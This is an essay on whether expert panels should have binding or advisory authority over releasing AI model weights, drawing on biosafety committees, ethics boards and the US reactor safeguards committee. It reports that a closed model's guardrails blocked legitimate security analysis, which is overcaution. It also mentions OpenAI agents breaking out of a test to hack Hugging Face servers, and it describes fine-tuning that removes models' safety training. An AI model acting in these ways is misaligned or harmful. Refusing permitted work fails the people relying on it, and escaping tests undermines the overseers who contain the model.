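# Binding and Advisory Authority for Expert Panels on Technology Release

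## Binding rulings, advice and the release of model weights

Governments, universities and companies often ask a panel of experts to judge whether a hazardous experiment, reactor, drug or publication should go ahead. Some panels can stop the project, while others can only advise a minister, an agency or a company, who may reject the advice. AI developers now face a decision of this kind whenever they consider publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, because nobody can take the weights back afterwards. If a panel judges that a model's weights should stay private, should the developer be able to publish them anyway?

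### Who can still say no, and who can still say yes

The final decision-maker is the person, company or agency that can lawfully act once the panel has reached its conclusion. For model weights, that is normally the developer. A binding ruling is a panel decision that the final decision-maker must follow unless a stated procedure, such as an appeal, sets it aside. An advisory opinion is a panel conclusion that the final decision-maker may lawfully reject.

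Many real arrangements fall between binding and advisory authority. Under a one-way veto, the panel's refusal is final, but somebody else can refuse what the panel has approved. Under a duty to give reasons, the final decision-maker must explain why, usually in public, if it rejects the panel's advice. An override is any lawful way of acting against a panel's conclusion, whoever holds the power to do it. A company that publishes against advice overrides its panel, and so does an appeal body that reverses a binding refusal.

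Two questions sort these powers better than the words "binding" and "advisory" do.

| Power | Who can still say no after the panel says yes? | Who can still say yes after the panel says no? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ruling | Only whoever runs the stated procedure for setting rulings aside | Only whoever runs that procedure |
| One-way veto | The final decision-maker, or another body whose consent the project needs | Nobody, short of a change in the rules |
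| Advisory opinion | The final decision-maker | The final decision-maker |
| Advisory opinion with a duty to give reasons | The final decision-maker, with an explanation | The final decision-maker, with an explanation |

A duty to give reasons leaves the power to decide with the final decision-maker, but it makes overriding a panel riskier, since the decision-maker has to put an argument on the record that critics can later compare with what happened. The value of this duty depends on who reads the reasons and what they can do about bad ones.

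A binding panel on the release of model weights would in practice work as a one-way veto, because its approval would hardly oblige a company to give away a model it had decided to sell. The argument therefore concerns the right-hand column of the table.

### What it means to publish weights

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, with a small amount of code to run it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Whoever has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers let users type into an application, some let paying customers send requests through a programming interface (an API), and some publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. People often call such models "open source", but most developers keep back the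 training data and training code. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

Publishing a model's weights is permanent because copies persist. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) this deters many casual wrongdoers. A motivated one can still find a copy that somebody else has stored or rehosted. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model or make them install fixes. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas users of downloaded weights have to choose to install the fix.

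Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can train that refusal away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on removing such safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues managed something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues also removed the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, though a developer can at least shut down such a service.

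Llama 2 is an old model, and defences have improved since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering harmful material out of the training data makes models about ten times more resistant to later tampering than defences added after training do. OpenAI reported that even deliberately corrupted versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. But researchers still struggle to measure how well such defences hold up against real attackers. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed.

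A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order worked, and the department could later reverse it. If the weights had been public, no such order could have recalled the copies already on thousands of hard drives.

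### Two errors that differ in kind

A panel on weight release can err by clearing weights that turn out to be dangerous or by holding back weights that would have done no harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Their point is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes models itself. They conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for concern for open models than for closed ones, because no later safeguard will make up for a mistake.

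This asymmetry favours caution, but how strongly depends on the odds and the stakes. Two things weaken it.

A new release may add little to what is already public. If anyone can already download the weights of a model with similar abilities, a refusal protects almost nobody. Risk assessors call the added danger the marginal risk of a release, and it is sensible to ask about it. But when a panel judges one model at a time, a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single approval looking like the mistake.

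The other is that a refusal, though reversible, still does some harm while it lasts. A model released a year late enters a field that has advanced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at several months. At that pace, a long enough delay amounts to a permanent refusal for most practical purposes.

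Staged access is the usual way to try to avoid the choice. The developer gives the model first to a few vetted users and widens access as evidence comes in. As long as users reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can reverse each stage and gather evidence easily. Publishing the weights, the last stage, is still irreversible, and testers who never held the weights may not have learned what determined people can do with them.

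### The price of keeping weights private

Withholding model weights harms research first. Some research on how models work internally and on how to make them safe requires the weights, which an API does not expose. Outsiders also need them to check a developer's claims. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which less wealthy laboratories and countries cannot afford, so they rely on published weights to enter the field. However, James Landay of Stanford HAI objects that without the training data, outsiders can run a model but cannot find out why it behaves as it does.

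The strongest evidence on defence comes from an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with a leading closed model, its safety guardrails blocked them, apparently because their work looked like an attack. They turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The open model worked, but this is one case, and a closed provider could have solved the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access.

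The third drawback of withholding weights is reduced competition. Customers who can run a model themselves can leave a supplier who raises prices, and can keep sensitive data on their own premises. A 2024 report from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, listed reducing a few large developers' control of the market among the benefits of open weights. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. That conclusion is two years and several generations of models old, so it is weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

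### Who decides now

In almost every case the developer decides whether to release model weights. US officials have talked about acting against Chinese laboratories but have "stopped short of restricting" them, according to a November 2026 Reuters story published by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models would exempt lower-cost open ones. This may change, as Uren (2026) noted in July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was weighing export restrictions that would cover open weights. For now, a panel's recommendation against publishing would be only advisory, and the developer could still publish immediately.

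That freedom became the subject of a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures that included sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and some twenty other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, and a later version carries about 270 names. The signatories urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", arguing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, free customers from dependence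 on one supplier and equip defenders, but conceded that developers cannot control weights after release. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but not that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to deploy. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. By August the investor David Sacks was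 mocking this as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. In October, Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Both camps have money at stake, since open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. Both accept that publication is permanent, and neither wants to ban open models altogether. They disagree about how much evidence should be required before a release. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a reasonable rule for a product that its maker can recall. But once a model's weights are published, any harm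 it demonstrates comes too late for anyone to withhold it. Testing before release avoids this problem, but Amodei did not specify who could stop the release of a model that failed.

An opinion article in Tech Policy Press addresses that gap, arguing that safety reviews have no force unless models that fail them are banned. It also quotes the standard reply, from the AI reporter Tony Peng, that published weights spread worldwide in minutes and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. Peng is right about a ban on using weights that are already published, but his objection is much weaker against a panel that refuses permission before publication, provided that the developer falls under the panel's authority. A developer in another country may not, which is presumably why Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective.

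### Legitimacy and accountability

A panel's power to decide is legitimate if those affected have good reason to accept it. The same is true of any body that can switch a technology off. The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5, for example, was effective, but the foreign customers who lost access had no say in it. A commentary in Lawfare argued that even after the department reversed its decision, the loss of trust among users around the world would be hard to repair.

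Accountability means that someone must explain a decision and can be corrected or sanctioned for it. Open weights make accountability much harder to assign. Nobody has settled whether the original developer, the stranger or only the criminal should answer for the damage if a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and passes it to a criminal.

When a panel only advises, the final decision-maker remains responsible for the outcome, and people who dislike it know whom to blame. When a panel can block a release, the developer can truthfully say that the decision was not its own. Responsibility then passes to experts whom the public did not elect and who will not bear the losses from an abandoned product or a stalled research programme. The people affected therefore have a stronger claim to know how the members were appointed, whether any of them work for a competitor, and where to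 appeal.

Leaving the decision with developers does not solve the legitimacy problem. Landay objects that, with closed models, a small number of firms decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values built in. A developer that publishes hazardous weights likewise decides for everyone who might suffer from them. But a panel's wrongful refusals are harder to notice than a developer's dangerous releases. The victims of a release may eventually find out, whereas the researchers and firms harmed by a refusal never had the model and may not know what they missed, so few of them will complain. Unless the panel has to publish its reasons and reopen old refusals, its members will hear mostly about the releases they should have stopped.

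## Institutional biosafety committees, whose refusal stops an experiment

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a panel at a university, hospital or company that reviews experiments with engineered genetic material, usually before they begin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, first drafted the rules in 1976, after scientists had met to discuss the dangers of splicing DNA. The current version, NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (April 2024), bars investigators from starting the riskier kinds of work until the committee has agreed. This gives the committee something close to a one-way veto, although the Guidelines do not expressly bar the institution's managers from overruling it.

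### How an experiment gets approved

A committee needs at least five members who together know the technology and can judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community, as a local health official might, and have no other tie to the institution. An institution that works at the two highest levels of containment must add a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories. Members who work on a project or have a financial stake in it may answer the committee's questions but take no other part in the review. NIH approves the list of members, but the institution picks and trains them and can set the committee's procedures.

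The investigator first proposes a containment level, from 1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to 4 (the most stringent), and files a signed registration that describes the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the organisms that will carry them and any foreign protein they are expected to produce. The committee then makes its own assessment of the containment level and checks that the rooms, procedures and staff training are good enough. The investigator has to go back to the committee to change the host organism or the source of the DNA. Members cannot conduct these reviews by email, according to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, because the agency wants the public to be able to attend meetings and read minutes.

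The amount of review depends on the hazard.

| Type of work | Approval under the 2024 Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where the microbe does not acquire it naturally and the change could weaken control of a disease | The local committee and the NIH director, both beforehand |
| Cloning genes for the most lethal toxins, such as botulinum | The local committee and NIH's Office of Science Policy, both beforehand |
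| Putting engineered genetic material into people | The committee at the trial site and every other regulator concerned, all beforehand |
| Engineering disease-causing agents, and many animal and plant experiments | The local committee, beforehand |
| Lower-risk work, such as growing a fragment of a virus's genome in cell culture | The investigator notifies the committee on starting, and it reviews the work afterwards |
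| Exempt work, such as DNA outside any cell or virus | None |

Where an experiment needs approval from both the local committee and NIH, neither can approve it on the other's behalf. In the drug-resistance cases, NIH has to publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment, and the investigator can petition NIH only with the local committee's agreement. A university committee can therefore stop an experiment that the NIH director would allow. If the Guidelines do not cover a type of experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH has set a containment level. The Guidelines' chapter on responsibilities provides no appeal against a refusal, so an investigator who is refused has to revise the plan or drop it.

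### Force through funding

The committee's power comes from a condition of NIH funding. An institution that accepts any NIH support for recombinant research agrees to conduct all its recombinant research under the Guidelines, whoever funds it. If it breaks the agreement, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project at fault and for the institution's other recombinant research, or require its prior approval for every such project. A dean who lets a refused experiment go ahead therefore risks the grants of colleagues who had no part in it.

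NIH's penalties are a strong deterrent, but they work only if somebody tells NIH about the breach. Any person may report one, and the institution must report its own violations within thirty days. The penalties fall on the institution. The Guidelines include no penalty for committee members who approve an experiment they should have refused.

NIH can only encourage institutions it does not fund to follow the rules. Many do so anyway to reassure the public, according to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* (2009), and some have to because a city, a state or a private funder requires it. But a company that has never taken an NIH grant can ignore its committee, or do without one, and NIH has no funding to withhold. Large AI developers get their money from investors and customers rather than research grants, so a binding panel on model weights would need some other means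 of enforcement.

A local committee also cannot authorize the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. As NIH explained in 2009, the Guidelines allow such a release only if another federal agency has jurisdiction and approves it. The policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 excludes field releases and covers only work in laboratories, which it defines to include animal quarters and clinics.

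This limit is a problem for anyone who wants to copy these committees for AI. Publishing a model's weights is much more like a field release than a contained experiment, because neither the weights nor the organisms can be recalled. American biologists let local committees decide on work that an institution can still correct, by tightening containment or stopping it, and left irreversible releases to federal agencies.

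### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH published the draft rules on 19 August 2026 in its *Request for Comment* (2026) and took comments until 19 October. No final version seems to have appeared. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes one, so the 2024 Guidelines will govern until at least spring 2027. A separate federal policy of July 2026 prohibits some of the riskiest life-science experiments, whatever a local committee decides.

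The biggest change NIH proposes is to the kind of research committees must review. They currently have to review work because it involves engineered genetic material, so a harmless engineered bacterium can need more paperwork than a natural pathogen. The new policy would cover biohazards in general: natural agents that cause human disease; genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants; and toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread). It would bind any institution that receives NIH funding, not just those funded for recombinant research, and would apply to all their research on these biohazards, including privately funded work. Institutions without NIH money would not be bound, though NIH has asked for ideas on how to win their voluntary compliance.

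NIH would allow delegated review, which the current rules forbid, to keep the extra work from overloading the committees. A single member or a small group could approve listed kinds of lower-risk research, such as work with well-characterised cell lines or with natural agents in the second of four risk groups. The reviewer could refer a doubtful case to the full committee and would have to notify it of every approval. This seems a sensible way to reduce the workload of a binding panel, although it would let one employee approve a colleague's experiment alone.

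Under the draft, NIH would keep its own approval for a shorter list of hazards, and the local committee would still have to agree. The list includes new, emerging or animal-borne agents for which federal biosafety guidance gives no containment level, and first requests to handle agents from the two most dangerous groups under lighter containment. The committee could require stricter containment than NIH had set, but not weaker. Drug-resistance transfers and toxin cloning, which need NIH's consent today, are not on the list. The draft gives committees the decision on research with the most dangerous toxins, so in some areas they would decide alone what they now decide with NIH.

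In exchange, NIH wants more oversight of institutions, which now register a committee and send yearly updates. The draft would require an authorised official to give NIH a written assurance that the institution complies with the policy, and no covered research could go ahead until NIH had approved the assurance. An assurance would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it, which would let the agency stop work across a whole institution without first going through individual grants.

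Institutions must already post the minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Under the draft, NIH would add a standard template and keep the minutes online for at least five years. It would do the same for incident reports, which outsiders now have to request under the Freedom of Information Act. These changes may be the most useful part of the draft for people whose projects were refused or who live near an approved project.

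Institutions would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours and submit a full report within 30 days. The category covers suspected laboratory infections, escapes that could threaten the community, any incident at the two highest containment levels and any failure to obtain the committee's approval. The present rules already require immediate notice of some exposures but give institutions 30 days to report violations (NIH 2026, comparison table). If an official let a refused experiment proceed, the institution would therefore have to report it within 24 hours. Institutions could also report near misses in confidence to a new national data centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless an infection or a release into the environment followed.

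### The rule that protects ethics boards

Local panels called institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on people and judge, among other things, whether a study's risks to its participants are acceptable. Federal regulations give them a one-way veto. Under 45 CFR 46.112, a Department of Health and Human Services rule, an institution's officials may turn down research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it hasn't. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same rule to the trials it regulates, and under *Review by institution* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, officials "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB".

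Section 46.113 of the regulations lets the board suspend a study if researchers break the board's conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

At least one official has tried to get around these rules. The federal Office for Human Research Protections' list of violations it has found (OHRP 2009) includes a case in which a board voted to suspend research and an institutional official "rescinded or delayed" the suspension. The office ruled that this broke both 46.112 and 46.113. The list names neither the institution nor the study, and the case does not show how often this happens.

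Biosafety committees have no rule as explicit as 46.112. Neither the chapter on responsibilities in the 2024 Guidelines nor the 2026 draft expressly bars officials from approving what the committee has refused. The refusal binds them indirectly, because the investigator may not begin without the committee's approval, the institution must make sure of that, and NIH can cut funds if it does not. An official who announced that a refused experiment would go ahead would put the whole institution in breach.

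Quieter pressure is harder to detect. The institution is responsible for the committee's effectiveness, appoints its members and may set its procedures, so a dissatisfied manager could change the committee instead of defying it. Neither text lists suspending approved work among the committee's functions. If a committee voted to halt an experiment and a manager told the laboratory to continue, the committee could report a violation but could not cite a provision as specific as 46.113. For some laboratories, state or city law, or the federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, may provide such authority.

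ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, wrote to NIH in March to ask for clear authority, standards and funding comparable to those of ethics boards and animal-care committees, and for a definition of the "institutional official" who answers for biosafety. In August NIH wrote that it wanted to strengthen the biosafety committees and make them more consistent with the other two. But it did not copy the provision that would do this most directly, which bars officials from approving research that a committee has refused. That provision would be easy to add, and it would settle whose decision stands when a committee and a vice-president disagree.

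### The national committee that could only advise

NIH also used to run a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the NIH director. Under NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), the most sensitive experiments needed a local committee's approval, the national committee's review and NIH's approval. Doctors running gene transfer trials, which put engineered genetic material into patients, could not enrol anyone until the national committee's review was over. The review was compulsory, but the director did not have to follow the committee's advice.

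The committee's best-known case, which went to court, involved scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria from which they had removed a gene that helps ice to form. They hoped this would protect crops from frost. It would have been the first outdoor release of engineered organisms to take place with NIH's approval. In 1982 a divided committee recommended the experiment, but the director held off. After the scientists revised their plan, the committee backed it without dissent, and the director approved it in 1983.

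The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued the government, and a trial judge halted the experiment in 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order. The National Environmental Policy Act required NIH to examine what might happen if the bacteria spread, and the court found that it had not done so properly. But the court lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving any other release. The Berkeley team sprayed its plants in 1987.

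A court stopped the release even though the panel had been unanimous and the director had followed it. The agency was responsible for an environmental analysis that was missing, and expert agreement did not make up for it. Outsiders could enforce the duty to give reasons because they knew about the decision in advance, had a law to invoke and could reach a judge while the bacteria were still in the laboratory. If a developer published model weights on the day it announced its decision, a lawsuit over poor reasons would come too late.

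In an April 2019 Federal Register notice, NIH ended the national committee's main job, the case-by-case review of gene transfer trials, and removed the committee's biosafety role from the Guidelines (NIH, 2019). The agency argued that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated these trials, that investigators were sending the same documents to both agencies, and that too little evidence remained to justify scrutiny that other clinical research did not receive.

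NIH had received 43 comments on the plan, few of which fully supported or opposed it. Some objectors valued the national committee's public debates about risky trials, which they thought the remaining reviewers would not replace. Others warned that local committees lacked the expertise to judge clinical protocols and had relied on the national one. NIH replied that this argument undermined the authority of the local committees, which had to review every gene transfer trial anyway. But a committee with a legal duty to review trials and full power to refuse them may still lack the expertise to judge them well.

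Several people had asked NIH to keep the national committee's functions in the Guidelines, which they thought safer than a charter. NIH answered that such committees' functions are usually set out in charters. It renamed the panel the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to discuss emerging biotechnologies in general instead of individual trials. NIH, which receives the panel's advice, thus decided what the panel would advise on. NIH could weaken the local committees in the same way, because it also writes the Guidelines. They have been better protected so far, perhaps because someone has to approve thousands of ordinary experiments.

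### Do the committees work?

Nobody seems to have shown whether biosafety committees prevent accidents, or how often they refuse projects that would have been harmless. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, found that some committees hardly met and others would not hand over useful records. The group had an agenda, and missing minutes do not prove that laboratories were unsafe, but committees that hardly met could not have refused many projects.

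Ethics boards have more explicit powers than biosafety committees, but OHRP has found some that did little substantive review, where members neither heard studies presented one by one nor discussed them. It has also found boards that approved research without enough information about the risks, including boards at the University of Washington in 2014 and Howard University in 2015. These findings come from investigations, so they don't show how the typical board performs, but they suggest that a panel can hold a firm legal veto and still review research very little.

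Recent evidence on biosafety committees is mostly testimony. ABSA International surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026 and attached anonymous comments to its letter. One respondent wanted outside regulators to sign off before work resumes after a serious breach, so that managers could not override their own safety officer. Another feared administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals with no outside check. A third, whose comment drew nine likes, complained that interpretations of laboratory safety vary wildly between institutions and urged NIH to look at how it validates each committee. The respondents have an interest in more authority and bigger budgets for their profession, and none of these comments documents a particular case, but they are also the people best placed to see such problems.

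The structural objection underlying these complaints is that the committee judges its own employer. The university gains money and prestige from the experiments under review, and three of the five members of a minimum-size committee can be on its payroll. A member who votes to refuse an experiment may hurt a colleague who may review that member's own work the next year. The conflict-of-interest rule does not address this problem, because it covers only members with a stake in the particular project.

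Defenders of these committees usually argue that members know which laboratories are careless and whether the ventilation works, while a distant panel would have to take the institution's word for it. The hardest cases also need joint approval with NIH, and the two community members are meant to bring an outside view. How independent they are depends on who recruits them. ABSA International wants institutions to have more say over these appointments because NIH's limits on how far away members may live, and its view of their conflicts of interest, shrink the pool. That may fill empty seats, but it would also give institutions more freedom in choosing their outside members.

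An institution can instead appoint an outside organisation as its official committee, according to NIH's *Externally Administered IBC FAQs* (2011). The reviewers are then not on the institution's payroll, but they still depend on its business, since it chooses the organisation and can presumably choose another. This weakness is greater at AI companies, where one firm may appoint the panel, pay it and profit from the release. In biology, NIH partly remedies the problem because it approves the committee's members, can punish the institution and does not depend on any one university.

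Better evidence may come once committees across the country post comparable minutes. Researchers will then be able to count refusals, see which institutions never refuse anything and compare those records with the incident reports. Until someone does that work, the case for these committees rests mainly on their legal design, and how much they change what happens in laboratories remains uncertain.

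## The US reactor safeguards committee, which advises in public

Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a commercial power reactor in the United States, a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards must review the application and publish its opinion, which the NRC may reject. Congress imposed this arrangement in 1957, after the NRC's predecessor had approved a reactor near Detroit despite the committee's doubts and had tried to keep those doubts private. The committee's core duties come from a statute that only Congress can change, whereas NIH could repurpose its national panel by rewriting a charter. The House of Representatives voted to change the statute in November 2026.

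### Compulsory advice

Five commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, head the NRC and make its final decisions. The agency's staff do most of the licensing work. The committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

The committee's duties come from two sections of the Atomic Energy Act, which are reprinted in *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023). Section 29 creates a committee of at most fifteen members with four-year terms and requires it to advise on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of safety standards. Section 182b requires it to review every application for a construction permit or an operating licence for a commercial reactor. Its report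 must go into the application record and must be public unless security classification prevents this.

Neither section requires the commissioners to accept the report, or to explain why if they don't. The law requires that the advice be obtained and published, but the commissioners still make the decision.

A review usually begins after the staff have examined much of the company's design and drafted a safety evaluation. A subcommittee questions the staff and the company, mostly in open session. The full committee, which planned ten meetings for 2026 (NRC, 2026), then hears the main points and agrees on a letter to the NRC's chair. Members who disagree can attach their own comments, and the staff normally reply in writing. Anyone may ask to speak. The industry's trade association and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the industry, both attended the committee's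 737th meeting in 2026, according to an NRC transcript.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. The plant, named after Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it burns. Engineers had hardly any experience running this type of reactor, and a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted a few weeks before the company applied. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its safeguards committee dated from 1953 and had no basis in statute.

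In June the committee told the AEC that it lacked the information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that research could answer the open questions in time for the company's schedule, and urged the AEC to expand its experiments with breeder reactors.

The AEC issued a construction permit on 4 August anyway, with conditions. It reasoned that the company would need a second licence to operate the plant, and that experiments could settle the committee's questions in the meantime. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, dissented. He had already mentioned the report while testifying to Congress, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked to see it. The AEC offered a copy only if the legislators kept it confidential, and they refused. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, alerted the governor of Michigan.

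Anderson then helped to write the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which is better known for limiting what nuclear companies owe after an accident. The act established the safeguards committee in law, required it to review every power reactor application and made its reports public. Congress did not give the committee a veto, so the AEC could still reject its advice.

Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. A federal appeals court set it aside in 1960, holding that the AEC had to find the plant safe before construction began. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). The majority held that the AEC could postpone its full safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent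 that once a company had spent millions on a plant, momentum would favor the company.

The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose metal plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The plant did not run again until 1970, and it closed permanently in 1972.

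Critics of nuclear power often say this story vindicates the committee, and it partly does. In 1956 the committee correctly said that nobody knew enough about breeders to promise that this one would be safe, but it did not foresee the accident that happened. It worried mainly that a melting core might collapse into a second, violent chain reaction and break through the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. In 1966 a loose plate started the melting, but no second reaction followed and the containment held. By then engineers had spent a decade on experiments and design changes, and the 1957 law had required the committee to review the plant again before it could operate.

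The outcome is also weak evidence in the AEC's favour, although its defenders could point out that the two-stage licence bought time for research and nobody was hurt. We can learn little about the odds of a melting that ends badly from one that ended well. To judge the committee's foresight, somebody would have to compare all its letters, including the favourable ones, with how the plants later performed, and nobody seems to have done so.

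The case is much better evidence about secrecy. If Murray had kept quiet, Congress and the unions might not have learned in time that the AEC's own experts had doubts.

### Overrides since 1957

The NRC, which took over the AEC's licensing work in the 1970s, has openly gone against the committee several times. One dispute concerned the pumps that cool the core after an accident. In some older boiling-water reactors, these pumps draw hot water from a pool inside the containment, and if the pressure there is too low, the water can boil as it enters the pump and damage it. Some owners' safety calculations relied on the extra pressure that the accident itself would create. The committee objected because a leak in the containment could then disable the pumps too. It wanted owners to show first that they had no practical way to fix the equipment, while the staff thought that better treatment of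 the uncertainties would be enough.

The staff presented both positions to the commissioners, who sided with the staff in March 2011. The Tennessee Valley Authority, whose Browns Ferry plant had been at the centre of the argument, later applied to raise the plant's power with a new analysis that no longer needed the extra pressure. The committee may have influenced this result despite losing the decision, although the utility could have had its own reasons, such as avoiding another long review.

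Another dispute followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The NRC's staff wanted to order owners of similar American reactors to fit filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent the containment. The committee preferred to set a performance standard and let owners choose how to meet it. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters straight away, required stronger vents and told the staff to work on a rule about filtering. In 2015 they dropped the rule, and so adopted neither the staff's plan nor the committee's alternative.

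The committee had more than publicity to back its advice on new rules. Under the NRC's own regulations, it could recommend that the commissioners start writing a rule, and they had to answer within 90 days and give their reasons if they declined. The NRC is now abolishing this requirement, which is comparable to the duty to give reasons in European drug law.

### The licensing boards next door

The same agency also has panels whose decisions are binding, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, which Congress authorised in 1962. A board normally has three members, one expert in legal procedure and two in technical fields, and works like a court. If a neighbour, a state or an environmental group objects to a licence and the objection meets the NRC's rules for a hearing, the board hears evidence and rules on the points in dispute.

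A board's initial decision is binding because it becomes the agency's own unless a party obtains review by the commissioners or they take up the case themselves. If a board rules for the company, the staff must still make their other safety findings before a licence can be issued, and the company may decide not to build.

| | Safeguards committee | Licensing board |
|---|---|---|
| What starts its work | An application for a reactor, under the present law | Usually an outsider's objection |
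| What it considers | Whether the reactor is safe enough, including problems that nobody else has raised | Mostly the points in dispute between the parties |
| What it produces | A public letter | A decision based on the evidence at the hearing |
| How the commissioners can go against it | By deciding otherwise | By reviewing the decision and reversing it |

The difference showed in January 1984, when a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in how Commonwealth Edison had checked its contractors' work. The refusal was binding, so the company could not load the fuel. It appealed, and in May an appeal board, a layer of review that the NRC has since abolished, sent the case back for more evidence. After further inspections and hearings, the licensing board approved the plant in October. The refusal had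 delayed the plant for months and forced the company to prove its case. Accounts differ on whether the formal review that followed corrected the board's judgment or completed it.

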